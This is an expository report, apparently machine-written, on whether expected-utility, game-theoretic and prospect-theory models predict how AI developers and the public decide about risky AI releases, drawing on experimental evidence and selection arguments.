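# Do rational-agent models predict how AI developers and the public respond to advanced AI?

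## What a rational-agent model says and what would make it adequate

A rational-agent model predicts what people or organisations will do by assuming that they have consistent preferences and coherent beliefs and choose the best option available. Economists use such models to study markets, political scientists use them to study elections and arms races, and analysts of the risks of advanced AI use them too, often without saying so. An analyst might need to predict whether a company will delay a new AI model that some of its staff consider dangerous, or whether voters will demand legal limits on AI after an accident. The obvious approach is to forecast what a rational actor would do in that position.

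How far to trust the forecast depends on what "rational" means, and the word has no settled meaning. In *Rationality*, a survey for economists, Blume and Easley (2007) remark that "no two economists share a common definition". In *(Ir)rationality in AI*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) found no agreed definition among AI researchers either. Applied work, though, usually starts from expected utility.

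### Expected utility

The chooser's preferences rank the possible outcomes from best to worst. The chooser's beliefs attach a probability to each outcome, given each option. The analyst turns the preferences into numbers, which economists call utilities, with higher numbers for outcomes the chooser likes more. The expected utility of an option is then the utility of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all the outcomes. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, for an act $A$ with possible outcomes $o$:

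$$EU(A)=\sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

Here $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the chooser does $A$, and $U(o)$ is the utility of $o$. The model predicts that the chooser will do the act with the highest total.

Suppose the company with the risky model gains 100 if it releases now and all goes well, loses 500 if the release ends in disaster, and gains a certain 30 if it delays. If the company believes the chance of disaster is 10%, release has an expected utility of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40, which is more than 30, so the rational-agent model predicts release. If the company believes the chance is 15%, the expected utility of release falls to 85 − 75 = 10, and the prediction changes to delay. A change of five percentage points in the company's belief reverses the prediction, even though its preferences are the same.

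The losses matter as much as the odds. Perhaps 400 of the 500 would fall on the public and only 100 on the company. A company that counts only its own losses faces a much milder gamble:

| Loss the chooser counts | Chance of disaster | Expected utility of release | Utility of delay | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10% | 40 | 30 | Release |
| 500 | 15% | 10 | 30 | Delay |
| 100 | 10% | 80 | 30 | Release |
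| 100 | 15% | 70 | 30 | Release |

A decision-maker who counts the whole loss prefers to delay release once the risk passes about 11.7%, while one who counts only the company's share prefers release until the risk reaches 35%. Both are rational in the model's sense. A single company may include both kinds of decision-maker, since a safety researcher may count losses that an investor leaves out.

The prediction should use the chooser's probabilities, but an analyst can also easily substitute their own. An analyst who puts the risk at 40% might forecast delay in every row of the table and be wrong every time, because the executives put it at 5%.

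### Where the numbers come from

The model needs figures like 100, 30 and −500, even though they look arbitrary, because predicting a choice under risk requires knowing how much worse one outcome is than another. A ranking alone would be easier to defend, since the company surely prefers a safe release to a delay and a delay to a disaster, but it is not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows this with a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. If being dry and unburdened is worth 10, being dry with an umbrella 5, and being wet 0, then taking the umbrella has an expected value of 5 and leaving it at home has an expected value of 4. If the values are instead 8, 4 and 2, the ranking is the same, but leaving the umbrella at home has the higher expected value, 4.4 to 4.

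The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 how to get that information from choices between gambles. Their method sets the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1, then finds the gamble between those two that the chooser likes exactly as much as the middle outcome. The utility of the middle outcome is the chance of the best outcome in that gamble. For the company that counts the whole loss, delay is 530/600 of the way from disaster to safe release, so its utility is about 0.883. The company is therefore indifferent between delaying and a gamble with an 88.3% chance of success and an 11.7% chance of disaster. This matches the earlier 11.7% because, with only three outcomes, the utilities represent only one fact about the company, which is the largest risk of disaster it will run rather than wait. An analyst who assigns utilities of 100, 30 and −500 is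 making a claim about that risk tolerance and should have some evidence for it.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern also proved when this procedure works. A person's choices fit some expected-utility formula if, and only if, the person's preferences satisfy four axioms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out:

- Completeness: for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
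- Transitivity: someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: for any good, middling and bad outcome, some mixture of the good and the bad is exactly as attractive as the middling one.
- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, it stays so when both come mixed with the same chance of some third thing.

The standard argument for Transitivity is the money pump. A person who prefers B to A, C to B and A to C will pay a little for each swap and end up with A again, but with less money. Continuity has the oddest consequence. It implies that any outcome, however terrible, is worth risking for some gain if its probability is small enough. Many people reject this when asked to risk their life for $10, yet they would cross a road to pick up a $10 note they had dropped. An executive who sincerely held that no benefit could justify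 any chance of human extinction, however small, would violate Continuity, and ordinary utility numbers could not describe that executive's choices.

People systematically break these axioms, especially Independence. Philosophers also dispute whether rationality requires them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls expected utility the prevailing theory but lists challenges from infinite values, goods that can't be compared, imprecise probabilities and risk aversion.

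Von Neumann and Morgenstern also assumed that gambles come with known probabilities, as roulette does. This gap matters more for AI, because nobody can give a developer the odds that an untried system will cause a disaster. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended the theory to cases like this. In his version, people rank acts, each of which yields a particular outcome in each possible state of the world. Savage proved that if those rankings obey his axioms, exactly one set of probabilities fits them, together with a utility scale. Choices therefore reveal beliefs as well as desires. For example, if a manager would rather stake a prize on "no serious incident this year" than on a fair coin landing heads, the manager thinks an incident is less likely than not.

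Savage's proof shows that an analyst could in principle infer a developer's beliefs from its choices, but the proof requires preferences over an enormous range of imaginary acts. Some of these are absurd, such as an act that produces bliss for everyone in the event that a plague kills everyone. An outside analyst sees only a few public decisions, some spending figures and what executives say about risk, and has to guess the rest.

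Savage's probabilities can also be badly wrong. A developer that puts the chance of disaster at one in a million, when the evidence supports one in ten, still fits the theory as long as its bets are consistent with one another. Blume and Easley insist that rationality requires neither full information nor correct beliefs. Economists call the separate assumption that everyone's beliefs are correct "rational expectations", a name Blume and Easley think is misleading.

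### Thin and thick rationality

So far the theory requires only consistency. This is thin rationality, and it is compatible with any goal. It is nearly useless for forecasting because, whether the company releases or delays, some set of utilities makes that choice the best one. Past behaviour helps less than one might hope, because a frontier AI release very often presents a new menu of options. Blume and Easley point out that an observer who knows only that someone chose consistently from one collection of menus can infer nothing about what that person will choose from a new one.

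Thick rationality adds specific goals to the consistency requirement, such as profit for a company, re-election for a politician or the firm's survival for a board. Fixing the goals lets the model rule out some actions, but it also makes a failed forecast ambiguous. If a profit-maximising model predicts release and the company delays, the company may have reasoned badly, or it may have reasoned well about something other than profit. The philosopher Jon Elster drew a related but more demanding distinction. *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy* (Mongin, 1991) describes Elster's thin theory as working with preferences and feasible options, while his broad theory concerns whether the beliefs and preferences are themselves rational. Thick rationality, as used here, allows even a foolish goal, provided the analyst states it.

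The agent's goal doesn't have to be selfish either. A parent who would die to save a child can maximise expected utility, and so can a researcher who gives up valuable shares to warn the public. The economist Amartya Sen suggested in 1977 that describing a person properly takes several preference rankings: one for narrow self-interest, one that includes sympathy for others, and one for commitments that may conflict with both. Forecasters often treat "rational" as "self-interested" because money is easy to measure, but self-interest is a substantive assumption that needs its own defence.

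Expected-utility theory also serves three different purposes, and success at one does not imply success at the others. It can advise people how to choose, explain how they reach their choices, or predict those choices without explaining them. The money pump argument gives people a reason to avoid circular preferences, but it is not evidence that they do avoid them. Blume and Easley complain that textbooks blur this distinction between advice and description, and they say that a descriptive theory which rests on such arguments "is not science, but metaphysics". Even a formula that fits everything a company does may not explain how people there make decisions. They may not have weighed utilities by probabilities, because other formulas, including ones on which the company fails to maximise, can fit the same choices. A forecaster can accept this uncertainty, but someone who hopes to change the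 company's mind may need to know how it reaches its decisions.

### When the best choice depends on others

A developer's best option often depends on what its rivals do. Game theory studies such situations using the Nash equilibrium, which the mathematician John Nash defined in 1950. It is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which every strategy is a best response to all the others. As a check, *The Nash equilibrium* (Holt and Roth, 2004) suggests imagining that all the players announce their strategies at once. In an equilibrium, none of them would want to reconsider.

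The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two suspects are held separately, and each can stay silent or confess. Each entry in the table gives suspect A's payoff first and suspect B's second, and higher numbers are better.

| | B stays silent | B confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays silent** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A confesses** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B stays silent, A gets 5 by confessing and 3 by staying silent. If B confesses, A gets 1 by confessing and 0 by staying silent. Confessing is therefore better for A either way, and the same is true for B. So both confess and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had stayed silent. Mutual confession is the only Nash equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) notes that the argument does not require greedy players. The payoffs can stand for any goals, so two organisations that each want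 to benefit humanity, but disagree about how, can also end up with an outcome that both consider worse. Some race models of AI development replace the prisoners with companies.

Real players do not behave quite as the table predicts. In January 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the Rand Corporation, had two colleagues play a game of this kind a hundred times. The players did not settle into always defecting, the move that corresponds to confessing. Nash commented that a hundred linked rounds are a different game from a single one, and that people cannot be expected to reason backwards from the last round to the first. Many later experiments also found substantial cooperation. Holt and Roth still defend the equilibrium, arguing that it shows where cooperation will be fragile even when it fails to predict how much people will cooperate.

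### What would make the model adequate

That defence is reasonable, but it sets a lower standard, and a forecaster should say beforehand which standard applies. Here, a model is adequate for a given forecast if it is at least as accurate as the available alternatives on the actors and choices in question. Those alternatives include a plain base rate (how often have companies in this position delayed?), models that include known habits of mind, and the judgement of people who know the firm. One correct forecast proves little, because a forecaster who always predicts "release" is right every time a company releases. Blume and Easley observe that a theory with better psychology can be less useful if it is too complex to apply, or if it needs data that nobody can collect outside a laboratory.

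A rational-agent model can reliably predict the direction of a response yet be useless for predicting its size, which policy arguments often need. In the release example, raising the chance of disaster lowers the expected utility of release for any utilities that rank disaster below success, so predicting the direction requires almost no other information. Predicting that the company will actually switch to delay requires knowing that its threshold is 11.7% and not 35%.

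How well a rational-agent model works also depends on how many people are choosing. Blume and Easley hold that economists should judge rational models by how well they explain markets and other aggregates rather than how well they predict one person. That standard may be fair for millions of voters, but only if their mistakes differ enough to cancel out. When one frightening news story pushes everybody the same way, the mistakes add up. The standard is much less suitable for frontier AI developers, because there are only a handful of them and the analyst may need to predict a single decision by one chief executive.

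Finally, it must be possible for the forecast to fail. An analyst who predicts a delay and sees a release can always say afterwards that the company must have valued speed more than anyone realised. In the classic example, a model of self-interested voters has trouble explaining why people vote, because one ballot almost never decides an election. Adding a taste for civic duty repairs the model, but the repaired model would have fitted any turnout. Green and Shapiro (1994), in *Pathologies of rational choice theory*, examined the theory's most celebrated uses in political science and argued that it had produced little that was both new and able to survive testing. Some critics replied that this was the wrong standard, and that the question should be whether the theory applies to a particular case. That may be right for explaining past events, but a forecaster has to specify the actors' goals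 and beliefs before the outcome is known.

Holt and Roth did this with a case unrelated to AI. American appellate judges had been competing for law clerks by making offers earlier and earlier, until they were hiring students two years ahead based on first-year grades. In their latest attempt to fix this, the judges stopped hiring for a year, until September 2003. Before it was clear whether the moratorium had worked, Holt and Roth published a prediction that it would not be enough in the long run, because each judge still had the same reason to make offers before the others did.

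## Do people maximise expected utility?

Holt and Roth could put their forecast on record because they had a good idea of what the judges wanted. Laboratory experimenters have more control because they set the payoffs and state the odds, so nobody can blame a failed prediction on a wrong guess about the probabilities. The French economist Maurice Allais designed the best-known experiment of this kind in 1953. It doesn't require knowing people's utilities, because no possible set of utilities is compatible with one common pattern of answers.

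### Allais's gambles

Allais asked people to choose between A and B, and then between C and D.

| Option | Chance of $5 million | Chance of $1 million | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| B | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| C | 0% | 11% | 89% |
| D | 10% | 0% | 90% |

Many people choose A over B because they would hate to end up with nothing when they could have had a guaranteed million. Many also choose D over C because 10% and 11% feel almost the same and five million is a lot more than one. Each choice is easy to defend on its own.

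Together they fit no utility function. Write $U(5)$, $U(1)$ and $U(0)$ for the utilities of five million, one million and nothing. If a person who maximises expected utility prefers A to B, then

$$U(1) > 0.10\,U(5)+0.89\,U(1)+0.01\,U(0)$$

and subtracting $0.89\,U(1)$ from both sides gives

$$0.11\,U(1) > 0.10\,U(5)+0.01\,U(0).$$

If the same person prefers D to C, then

$$0.10\,U(5)+0.90\,U(0) > 0.11\,U(1)+0.89\,U(0)$$

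and subtracting $0.89\,U(0)$ gives

$$0.10\,U(5)+0.01\,U(0) > 0.11\,U(1).$$

This is the exact reverse of the earlier result. Assuming the person is more cautious or greedier doesn't remove the contradiction, because it holds whatever the three numbers are.

These choices violate the Independence axiom. A and B share an 89% chance of a million dollars, and C and D share an 89% chance of nothing. Independence requires people to ignore these shared parts, and without them the two choices are identical. People don't ignore them, because the shared part makes A a sure thing. Psychologists call this the certainty effect. It also means people will often give up more to cut a risk from 1% to zero than from 11% to 10%. If voters think about AI this way, a promise that a system is completely safe will move them much more than an equally large reduction in a risk that remains.

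### Ellsberg's urns

Daniel Ellsberg popularised a different problem in 1961, which John Maynard Keynes had described forty years earlier. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black balls. Another holds 100 balls, all red or black, in an unknown mix. A person names a colour, picks an urn and wins a prize if a ball drawn from it is that colour. Many people prefer the urn with the known mix whether they bet on red or black.

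Suppose such a person thinks the chance of drawing red from the unknown urn is $q$. Preferring the known urn for red implies

$$0.5\,U(\text{win})+0.5\,U(\text{lose}) > q\,U(\text{win})+(1-q)\,U(\text{lose})$$

which holds only if $q$ is below 0.5. Preferring the known urn for black implies that $1-q$ is below 0.5, so $q$ must be above 0.5. No probability does both. Savage had shown how to read a person's beliefs off their bets, but these bets don't correspond to any coherent belief.

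Economists call this preference for known odds ambiguity aversion. It may matter more than Allais's problem for AI, where the odds of a disaster are unknown. A regulator who dislikes unknown odds may reject a new AI system and accept an older technology, even if their best guess is that the two are equally dangerous. An executive who feels sure of the company's own risk estimate treats the odds as known, so the executive and the regulator could disagree about releasing the system even if they share a best guess about the risk.

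### Prospect theory

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published the leading alternative, prospect theory, in 1979 and revised it in 1992. It makes two changes to expected utility. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, which is often the status quo, and they replace probabilities with decision weights. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, use this version, where $z$ is the amount gained or lost and $p$ is its probability:

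$$v(z)=\begin{cases} z^{\alpha} & \text{if } z>0\\ -(-z)^{\beta} & \text{if } z\le 0\end{cases}\qquad\qquad w(p)=\frac{\delta p^{\gamma}}{\delta p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}}$$

The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ control how quickly the subjective value of gains and losses grows with their size. When $\gamma$ is below 1, people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little, while $\delta$ moves the whole weighting curve up or down. The team fitted the formula to 8,906 answers from 179 Swiss students, who named the sure amount they considered as good as each of 50 gambles. The best fit was roughly $\alpha=0.8$, $\beta=1.2$, $\delta=0.9$ and $\gamma=0.5$.

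Take a 10% chance of winning 100. The decision weight is

$$w(0.1)=\frac{0.9\times 0.1^{0.5}}{0.9\times 0.1^{0.5}+0.9^{0.5}}\approx 0.23$$

so a 10% chance counts as if it were 23%. The equivalent sure amount is $(0.23\times 100^{0.8})^{1/0.8}$, or about 16, although the gamble pays only 10 on average. The same steps give the other rows of this table.

| Gamble | Average result | Equivalent sure amount |
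|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of winning 100 | +10 | +16 |
| 90% chance of winning 100 | +90 | +67 |
| 10% chance of losing 100 | −10 | −29 |
| 90% chance of losing 100 | −90 | −77 |

People with these parameters overpay for long shots and insurance. They also settle for too little when a gain is likely, and gamble when a loss is likely. Researchers call this the fourfold pattern. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, illustrates half of it with an example in which people pay more than $1 for a 1% chance of winning $100, and more than $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $100.

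The Swiss gambles offered either gains or losses, never both, so the formula above leaves out loss aversion. For mixed gambles, prospect theory multiplies the value of losses by an extra factor, which Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992 at about 2.25. Someone with that factor would refuse a coin toss that wins $150 or loses $100. Expected utility has trouble explaining such refusals. The economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that if a person maximises the expected utility of wealth and would refuse a coin toss to win $110 or lose $100 at every level of wealth, they must also refuse a coin toss that could lose them $1,000, however large the prize. Hardly anyone would refuse every such bet, and loss aversion can explain the small refusal without implying that they would.

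Reference points make prospect theory useful for thinking about AI companies, but also hard to test. A board may experience a delay as a loss if it has announced a launch date, but as a slightly smaller gain if it has promised nothing. If the bottom row of the table applies to companies, a developer that thinks it is probably losing the race will take risks it would refuse if it were ahead. But prospect theory does not specify the board's reference point, and a forecaster who chooses one after seeing the decision can explain any decision, just as a taste for civic duty can explain any turnout.

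The experimental patterns have replicated well. Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 evidence came from 20 questions, each a choice between two options. Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, describe these questions as forming 13 contrasts. They put them to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages, changing only the currencies and having everyone answer every question. The results replicated for 94% of the questions and 12 of the 13 contrasts, though the effects were somewhat smaller than in the original and varied both between and within countries. Because Kahneman and Tversky picked their questions to expose failures of expected utility, the replication is strong evidence that the failures exist, but not of how often they would make a forecast about some other choice wrong.

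### Preferences or mistakes?

Someone who pays 16 for a gamble worth 10 on average may like long shots or may be bad at working out what the gamble is worth. The difference matters to a forecaster because more time and better analysts could correct a mistake, but there is no reason to expect them to change a liking for long shots.

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tested this using "mirrors", which are described like lotteries but pay a certain amount. The mirror of a 10% chance of $25 pays 10% of $25, or $2.50, every time, so attitudes to risk can't affect its value. Subjects made the same errors with mirrors as with lotteries, often just as strongly. They behaved as if they were distorting probabilities and were averse to losses, although mirrors involved no probabilities or possible losses. Subjects who made larger errors with mirrors also tended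 to make larger errors with lotteries. Oprea concluded that much of what looks like an attitude to risk comes from the difficulty of working out what a complicated option is worth. For example, people who can't work out a value could be guessing something near the middle, which is too high for long shots and too low for near-certainties.

In the main reply, *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) re-analysed Oprea's data and found that 75% of his subjects had made errors on the comprehension questions. Those subjects produced the match between lotteries and mirrors. They also ranked a plainly worse option above a better one 5 to 10 times as often as subjects in earlier studies. Banki and colleagues blame a confusing experimental design.

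Finding similar patterns without risk also doesn't contradict Kahneman and Tversky's theory, because they originally based their ideas about the value of gains and losses on riskless choices.

The comment greatly weakens the claim that complexity explains the behaviour of people who understand what they are choosing, but it doesn't show that complexity is harmless. If confused people produce the fourfold pattern even for sure payments, then confusion is enough to produce it. Deciding whether to release a frontier AI model is far more confusing than valuing one of those payments. Complexity may also matter for Ellsberg's urns. People who dislike unknown odds also tend to dislike compound lotteries, in which one lottery determines the odds of another. De Clippel and coauthors found this link mainly among people who find compound lotteries complex.

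### Students and executives

Most of this evidence comes from students and other ordinary volunteers, and people who run companies might do better. *Are CEOs Expected Utility Maximizers?* (List and Mason, 2009) compared 29 chief executives of Costa Rican coffee mills, recruited at an industry conference, with 101 students from the University of Costa Rica. Everyone first earned money in other experiments, at least $100 for the executives and $10 for the students, so that the losses would feel real. They then chose one gamble from each of 40 pairs. The executives could lose $80, $30 or nothing, and the students a tenth as much. In one pair, the executives chose between a gamble with a 5% chance of losing $80 and a 35% chance of losing $30, and another with a 1% chance of losing $80 and a 40% chance of losing $30.

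If people maximise expected utility, a given change in the probability of the worst outcome should matter equally to them whether that probability starts high or low. List and Mason found that neither students nor executives behaved this way. The two groups also differed by a statistically significant amount, with the executives more averse to risk when extreme outcomes became more likely, but their estimated willingness to pay for safety was almost identical. A typical member of either group would pay about $1.70 to cut the risk of the worst loss from 10% to 5%, which saves $2.50 on average, and about $1.35 to cut it from 5% to 2.5%, which saves $1.25 on average.

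List and Mason conclude that cost-benefit analysis based on expected utility understates what people would pay to avoid unlikely disasters. Their examples support this for the 5% risk, where people would pay more than the average saving, but not for the 10% risk, where they would pay much less. The sample of executives was also small. List and Mason acknowledge that choosing between printed gambles for $80 may be very different from making decisions in real markets.

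*Skewness Seeking* (Åstebro, Mata and Santos-Pinto, 2022) reports another experiment that supports this conclusion. College students and mature executives both took more risk when a gamble offered a small chance of an unusually large win. Investors in frontier AI face roughly this kind of bet.

The evidence on politicians is broader. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer collected experiments that researchers had run in parallel on political elites and ordinary citizens, and tested whether the same treatment changed the two groups' answers by different amounts. *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer* (Guntermann and Lenz, 2022) reports that the difference was statistically significant in only 19 of the 162 comparisons, or 11.7%, and that this result survived many of the replication's robustness tests. Kertzer also found that elites and the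 public hold similar views on foreign policy once he allowed for their different demographics. His abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020), attributes many of the apparent gaps in attitudes to elites' demographic makeup rather than their knowledge. In later work, the political scientist Curtis Bram ran five experiments on local politicians, state legislators and members of the public, and found the groups about equally willing to entrench their own party's power.

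A difference that isn't statistically significant may still be real, especially when few elites took part. These experiments also rarely give experts the staff, data and months of discussion they would have at work. Still, analysts need evidence beyond executives' position to expect them to reason much better than students, and the experiments so far provide little.

### How large the errors are

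Showing that people violate an axiom is easier than showing that the violations ruin predictions. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, measured how much the violations affect predictions, using 9,831 pairs of gambles, over thirty times as many as in the largest earlier data set. They paid participants according to one of their choices, picked at random. They used a neural network to search for the utility function that best predicted people's choices on about 9,000 of the pairs, rather than assuming a particular one, and tested it on about 1,000 new pairs. They fitted and tested prospect theory in the same way, then loosened the restrictions until the network could use any information about both gambles.

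| Theory | Problems where it predicted the majority's choice |
|---|---|
| Expected utility | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | 84.15% |
| Unrestricted neural network | 84.81% |

Expected utility does surprisingly well here, predicting the majority's choice in four out of five new problems. That is only 3.4 percentage points behind a neural network with no psychological assumptions. Random guessing would be right about half the time, so expected utility achieves roughly 90% of the network's improvement over chance. Prospect theory is less than one percentage point more accurate than expected utility. The mixture model, which switches between two utility functions and two weighting functions depending on the problem, closes most of the remaining gap to the network.

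The score is generous, though, because a theory that predicts 55% of people will choose a gamble gets full credit when 90% do. The classic theories were also fitted to data on thousands of similar choices, which no analyst of AI companies will ever have. They fell furthest behind when one gamble was better in every way, and when people had to choose between likely losses and high uncertainty. A developer that expects to lose its lead if it waits, and has little idea what will happen if it doesn't, faces the second kind of choice.

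Predicting how much people will pay is harder than predicting which of two gambles they will pick. For the Swiss students, Fudenberg and colleagues compared each theory with the best prediction that anyone could make from the prizes and odds alone, which is the average answer for each gamble. They call the result completeness:

$$\text{completeness}=\frac{\text{error of a naive rule}-\text{error of the theory}}{\text{error of the naive rule}-\text{lowest achievable error}}$$

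The naive rule, that everyone values a gamble at its average payoff, had a mean squared error of 103.81, compared with 68.43 for prospect theory and 65.58 for the best possible prediction. Prospect theory therefore achieved 35.38 of the possible 38.23 reduction in error, so its completeness is about 92%.

Expected utility does much worse on this measure. In *How Flexible Is That Functional Form?*, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2026) found that prospect theory was 95% complete on the half of the Swiss gambles that offered gains, while a model called disappointment aversion was only 27% complete. Disappointment aversion includes a standard form of expected utility as a special case, so that form can't score above about 27% either.

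The scale starts from a rational-agent model, so the 27% doesn't mean that such models miss three quarters of human behaviour. Someone who values every gamble at its average payoff is maximising expected utility with no aversion to risk, and the 27% is what a more flexible version of that model adds. In money terms, the naive rule's typical miss (the square root of its mean squared error) was about 10.2, prospect theory's was 8.3, and the best possible formula's was 8.1. Even the best possible formula cuts the typical miss by only about a fifth, because people disagree about what the same gamble is worth.

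Information about the person improves predictions more than refining the formula does. Fudenberg and colleagues sorted students into three groups using their answers to just five gambles, then fitted prospect theory to each group. The squared error fell to 57.14, well below 65.58, the lowest error possible for any formula that treats everyone alike. An analyst forecasting one chief executive's choices may therefore gain more from that executive's record than from a better general theory of choice.

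Prospect theory's high score is also partly due to its flexibility. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang generated artificial data constrained by little more than the rule that better gambles are worth more, and found that prospect theory could fit almost any such data fairly well. On average, its error was 28% of the naive rule's. Most of its real success came from one parameter, the curvature of the weighting function, which improved the fit a lot while adding only modest flexibility. Prospect theory is less flexible when gambles have more outcomes. With six outcomes, its error on artificial data was 83% of the naive rule's.

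That flexibility is still modest compared with that of machine learning. In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) fitted models to some groups of subjects and tested them on others. Machine-learning algorithms slightly outperformed expected utility and prospect theory within a group, but sometimes failed badly across groups. Prospect theory's error across groups was usually between 1.02 and 2.62 times the best achievable, while one popular algorithm's ranged from 1.02 to 6.42 times. The algorithms did badly mainly when the gambles changed, and predicted about as well as the economic models when only the people changed. Since AI companies keep facing new kinds of decision, this favours simple theories over elaborate fits to past behaviour.

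Small average errors can still reverse a particular forecast. For the company that counts the whole loss of 500, expected utility predicted release at a 10% risk, because release scored 40 and delay 30. If the utilities stay the same but the Swiss students' decision weights replace the probabilities, the 90% chance of success counts as 0.73 and the 10% chance of disaster as 0.23. Release then scores 0.73 × 100 − 0.23 × 500 = −42, so the prediction changes to delay. The highest risk that the company will accept falls from 11.7% to about 2%.

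The company that counts only 100 of the losses also becomes more cautious, but its limit falls only from 35% to about 22%, so it still releases at a 10% risk. A board may not weigh risks as Swiss students do. If it does, and it counts the whole loss, the two theories predict opposite actions when it puts the risk between about 2% and 11.7%, and the same action outside that range.

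## The argument that people behave as if they were rational

Economists have a standard reply to the evidence from gambles. They concede that hardly anyone multiplies utilities by probabilities before launching a product, but argue that people may still end up choosing as if they did. This as-if defence makes three claims:

- An analyst should judge a model by its predictions, even if its assumptions are false.
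- Competition removes the people and companies that stray far from maximising.
- Budgets and market rules make groups behave predictably, even when the individuals in them choose badly.

If all this is right, an analyst can forecast what an AI company will do without knowing how its executives think.

### Judging a model by its predictions

Friedman (1953), in *The methodology of positive economics*, argued that a theory's validity depends only on how well it predicts. His best-known example (quoted on the economics site Evonomics) is an expert billiard player. The player can't solve equations about angles and collisions during a game, but assuming that the player can would give good predictions of the shots. Friedman trusted this assumption because a player who couldn't reach roughly the same results as the equations wouldn't be an expert.

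It is reasonable to judge a model by the accuracy of its forecasts, and the definition of an adequate model in this report is based on accuracy too. But the rational-agent model may not meet Friedman's standard. The billiard player in his example has taken thousands of shots and seen where each ball went. No executive has that kind of practice at releasing systems that might cause a disaster, so an executive's expertise doesn't imply that they choose as a perfect calculator would.

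*The economic consequences of homo economicus* (Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer, 2013) reviews several critics of Friedman's test, including the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who objected that it gives no guidance about new circumstances. This is a serious problem for predicting responses to AI. Suppose a model has correctly predicted ten of a company's product launches in calm years. Whether it will also predict what the company does after a fatal accident depends on why it worked before, and an analyst can only find that out by examining the assumptions that Friedman said to ignore.

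### Competition as a filter

One possible reason the model keeps working is that companies that choose badly go out of business. The classic source is Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they had picked at random, only one of which had petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where the travellers will be later, although none of them planned the route.

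Alchian applied the same reasoning to wages. Suppose wages rise, and every business owner tells a researcher that they still employ the same number of people. The companies that already used less labour now have lower costs than their rivals, so more of them survive. The average company ends up using less labour, as a profit-maximising model predicts, even if no owner responded to the wage rise.

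However, Alchian did not think the survivors would be maximisers. A company survives by making a positive profit, which only requires it to do better than its actual competitors, "even if all the competitors loaf". He also thought that the more uncertain the world, the more likely profits are to go to the "venturesome and lucky" instead of the careful. Long survival doesn't prove skill either. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off to toss coins, once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when its two players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing.

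Alchian assumed much less about firms than economists usually do. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, note that most economic models have firms maximising profits with full knowledge of their technology and prices. Alchian expected firms to copy whatever seemed to have worked for others, because uncertainty prevents them from identifying the best action. A forecaster who applied his argument would predict that AI developers will imitate the most successful developer, including any habits that had nothing to do with its success.

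Selection could still push AI companies in a predictable direction. Frontier developers need capital, skilled researchers and customers. If investors back whoever has the strongest new model, researchers want to work on it and customers switch to it, a company that waits will find all three harder to get. The companies that remain at the frontier will then be the ones that moved fast, whether their leaders are terrified of the technology or indifferent to the danger. Selection may also work the same way inside a company, as boards replace cautious executives and worried employees resign.

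This filter may not be precise. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so one lucky research result can matter more than years of good judgement. A developer with a rich parent company or patient investors can also operate at a loss for a long time. Selection among voters is even weaker, because people keep the vote whatever mistakes they make, and a single voter gains almost nothing from being right.

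The filter also works badly when the main danger is rare, shared by everyone and impossible to repeat. Suppose an industry has many fast developers, which grow by 50% a year, and many careful ones, which grow by 20%. Only the fast ones can cause a disaster. If a disaster destroys just the company responsible, and each fast company has a 25% chance of causing one every year, the fast group grows by only 12.5% a year (1.5 × 0.75 = 1.125), and the careful group overtakes it. But if a single disaster would destroy every company, caution gives no advantage in survival.

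| Who a disaster destroys | Yearly chance | Growth of fast group | Growth of careful group | Group that gains share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company responsible | 5% per fast company | 42.5% | 20% | Fast |
| The company responsible | 25% per fast company | 12.5% | 20% | Careful |
| Every company | 5% for the industry | 50% until the disaster | 20% until the disaster | Fast |
| Every company | 25% for the industry | 50% until the disaster | 20% until the disaster | Fast |

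With private losses, the careful group gains share once the yearly risk passes 20%. With shared losses, no risk is high enough.

Rare disasters also make it hard to learn from experience. If the yearly chance of a shared disaster is 1%, the industry has about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one. Its executives would then have the same ten-year record as if the technology were safe. Alchian pointed out that trial and error leads towards the best action only if people can tell which trials succeeded. They can't when conditions keep changing, and trial and error then "becomes survival or death".

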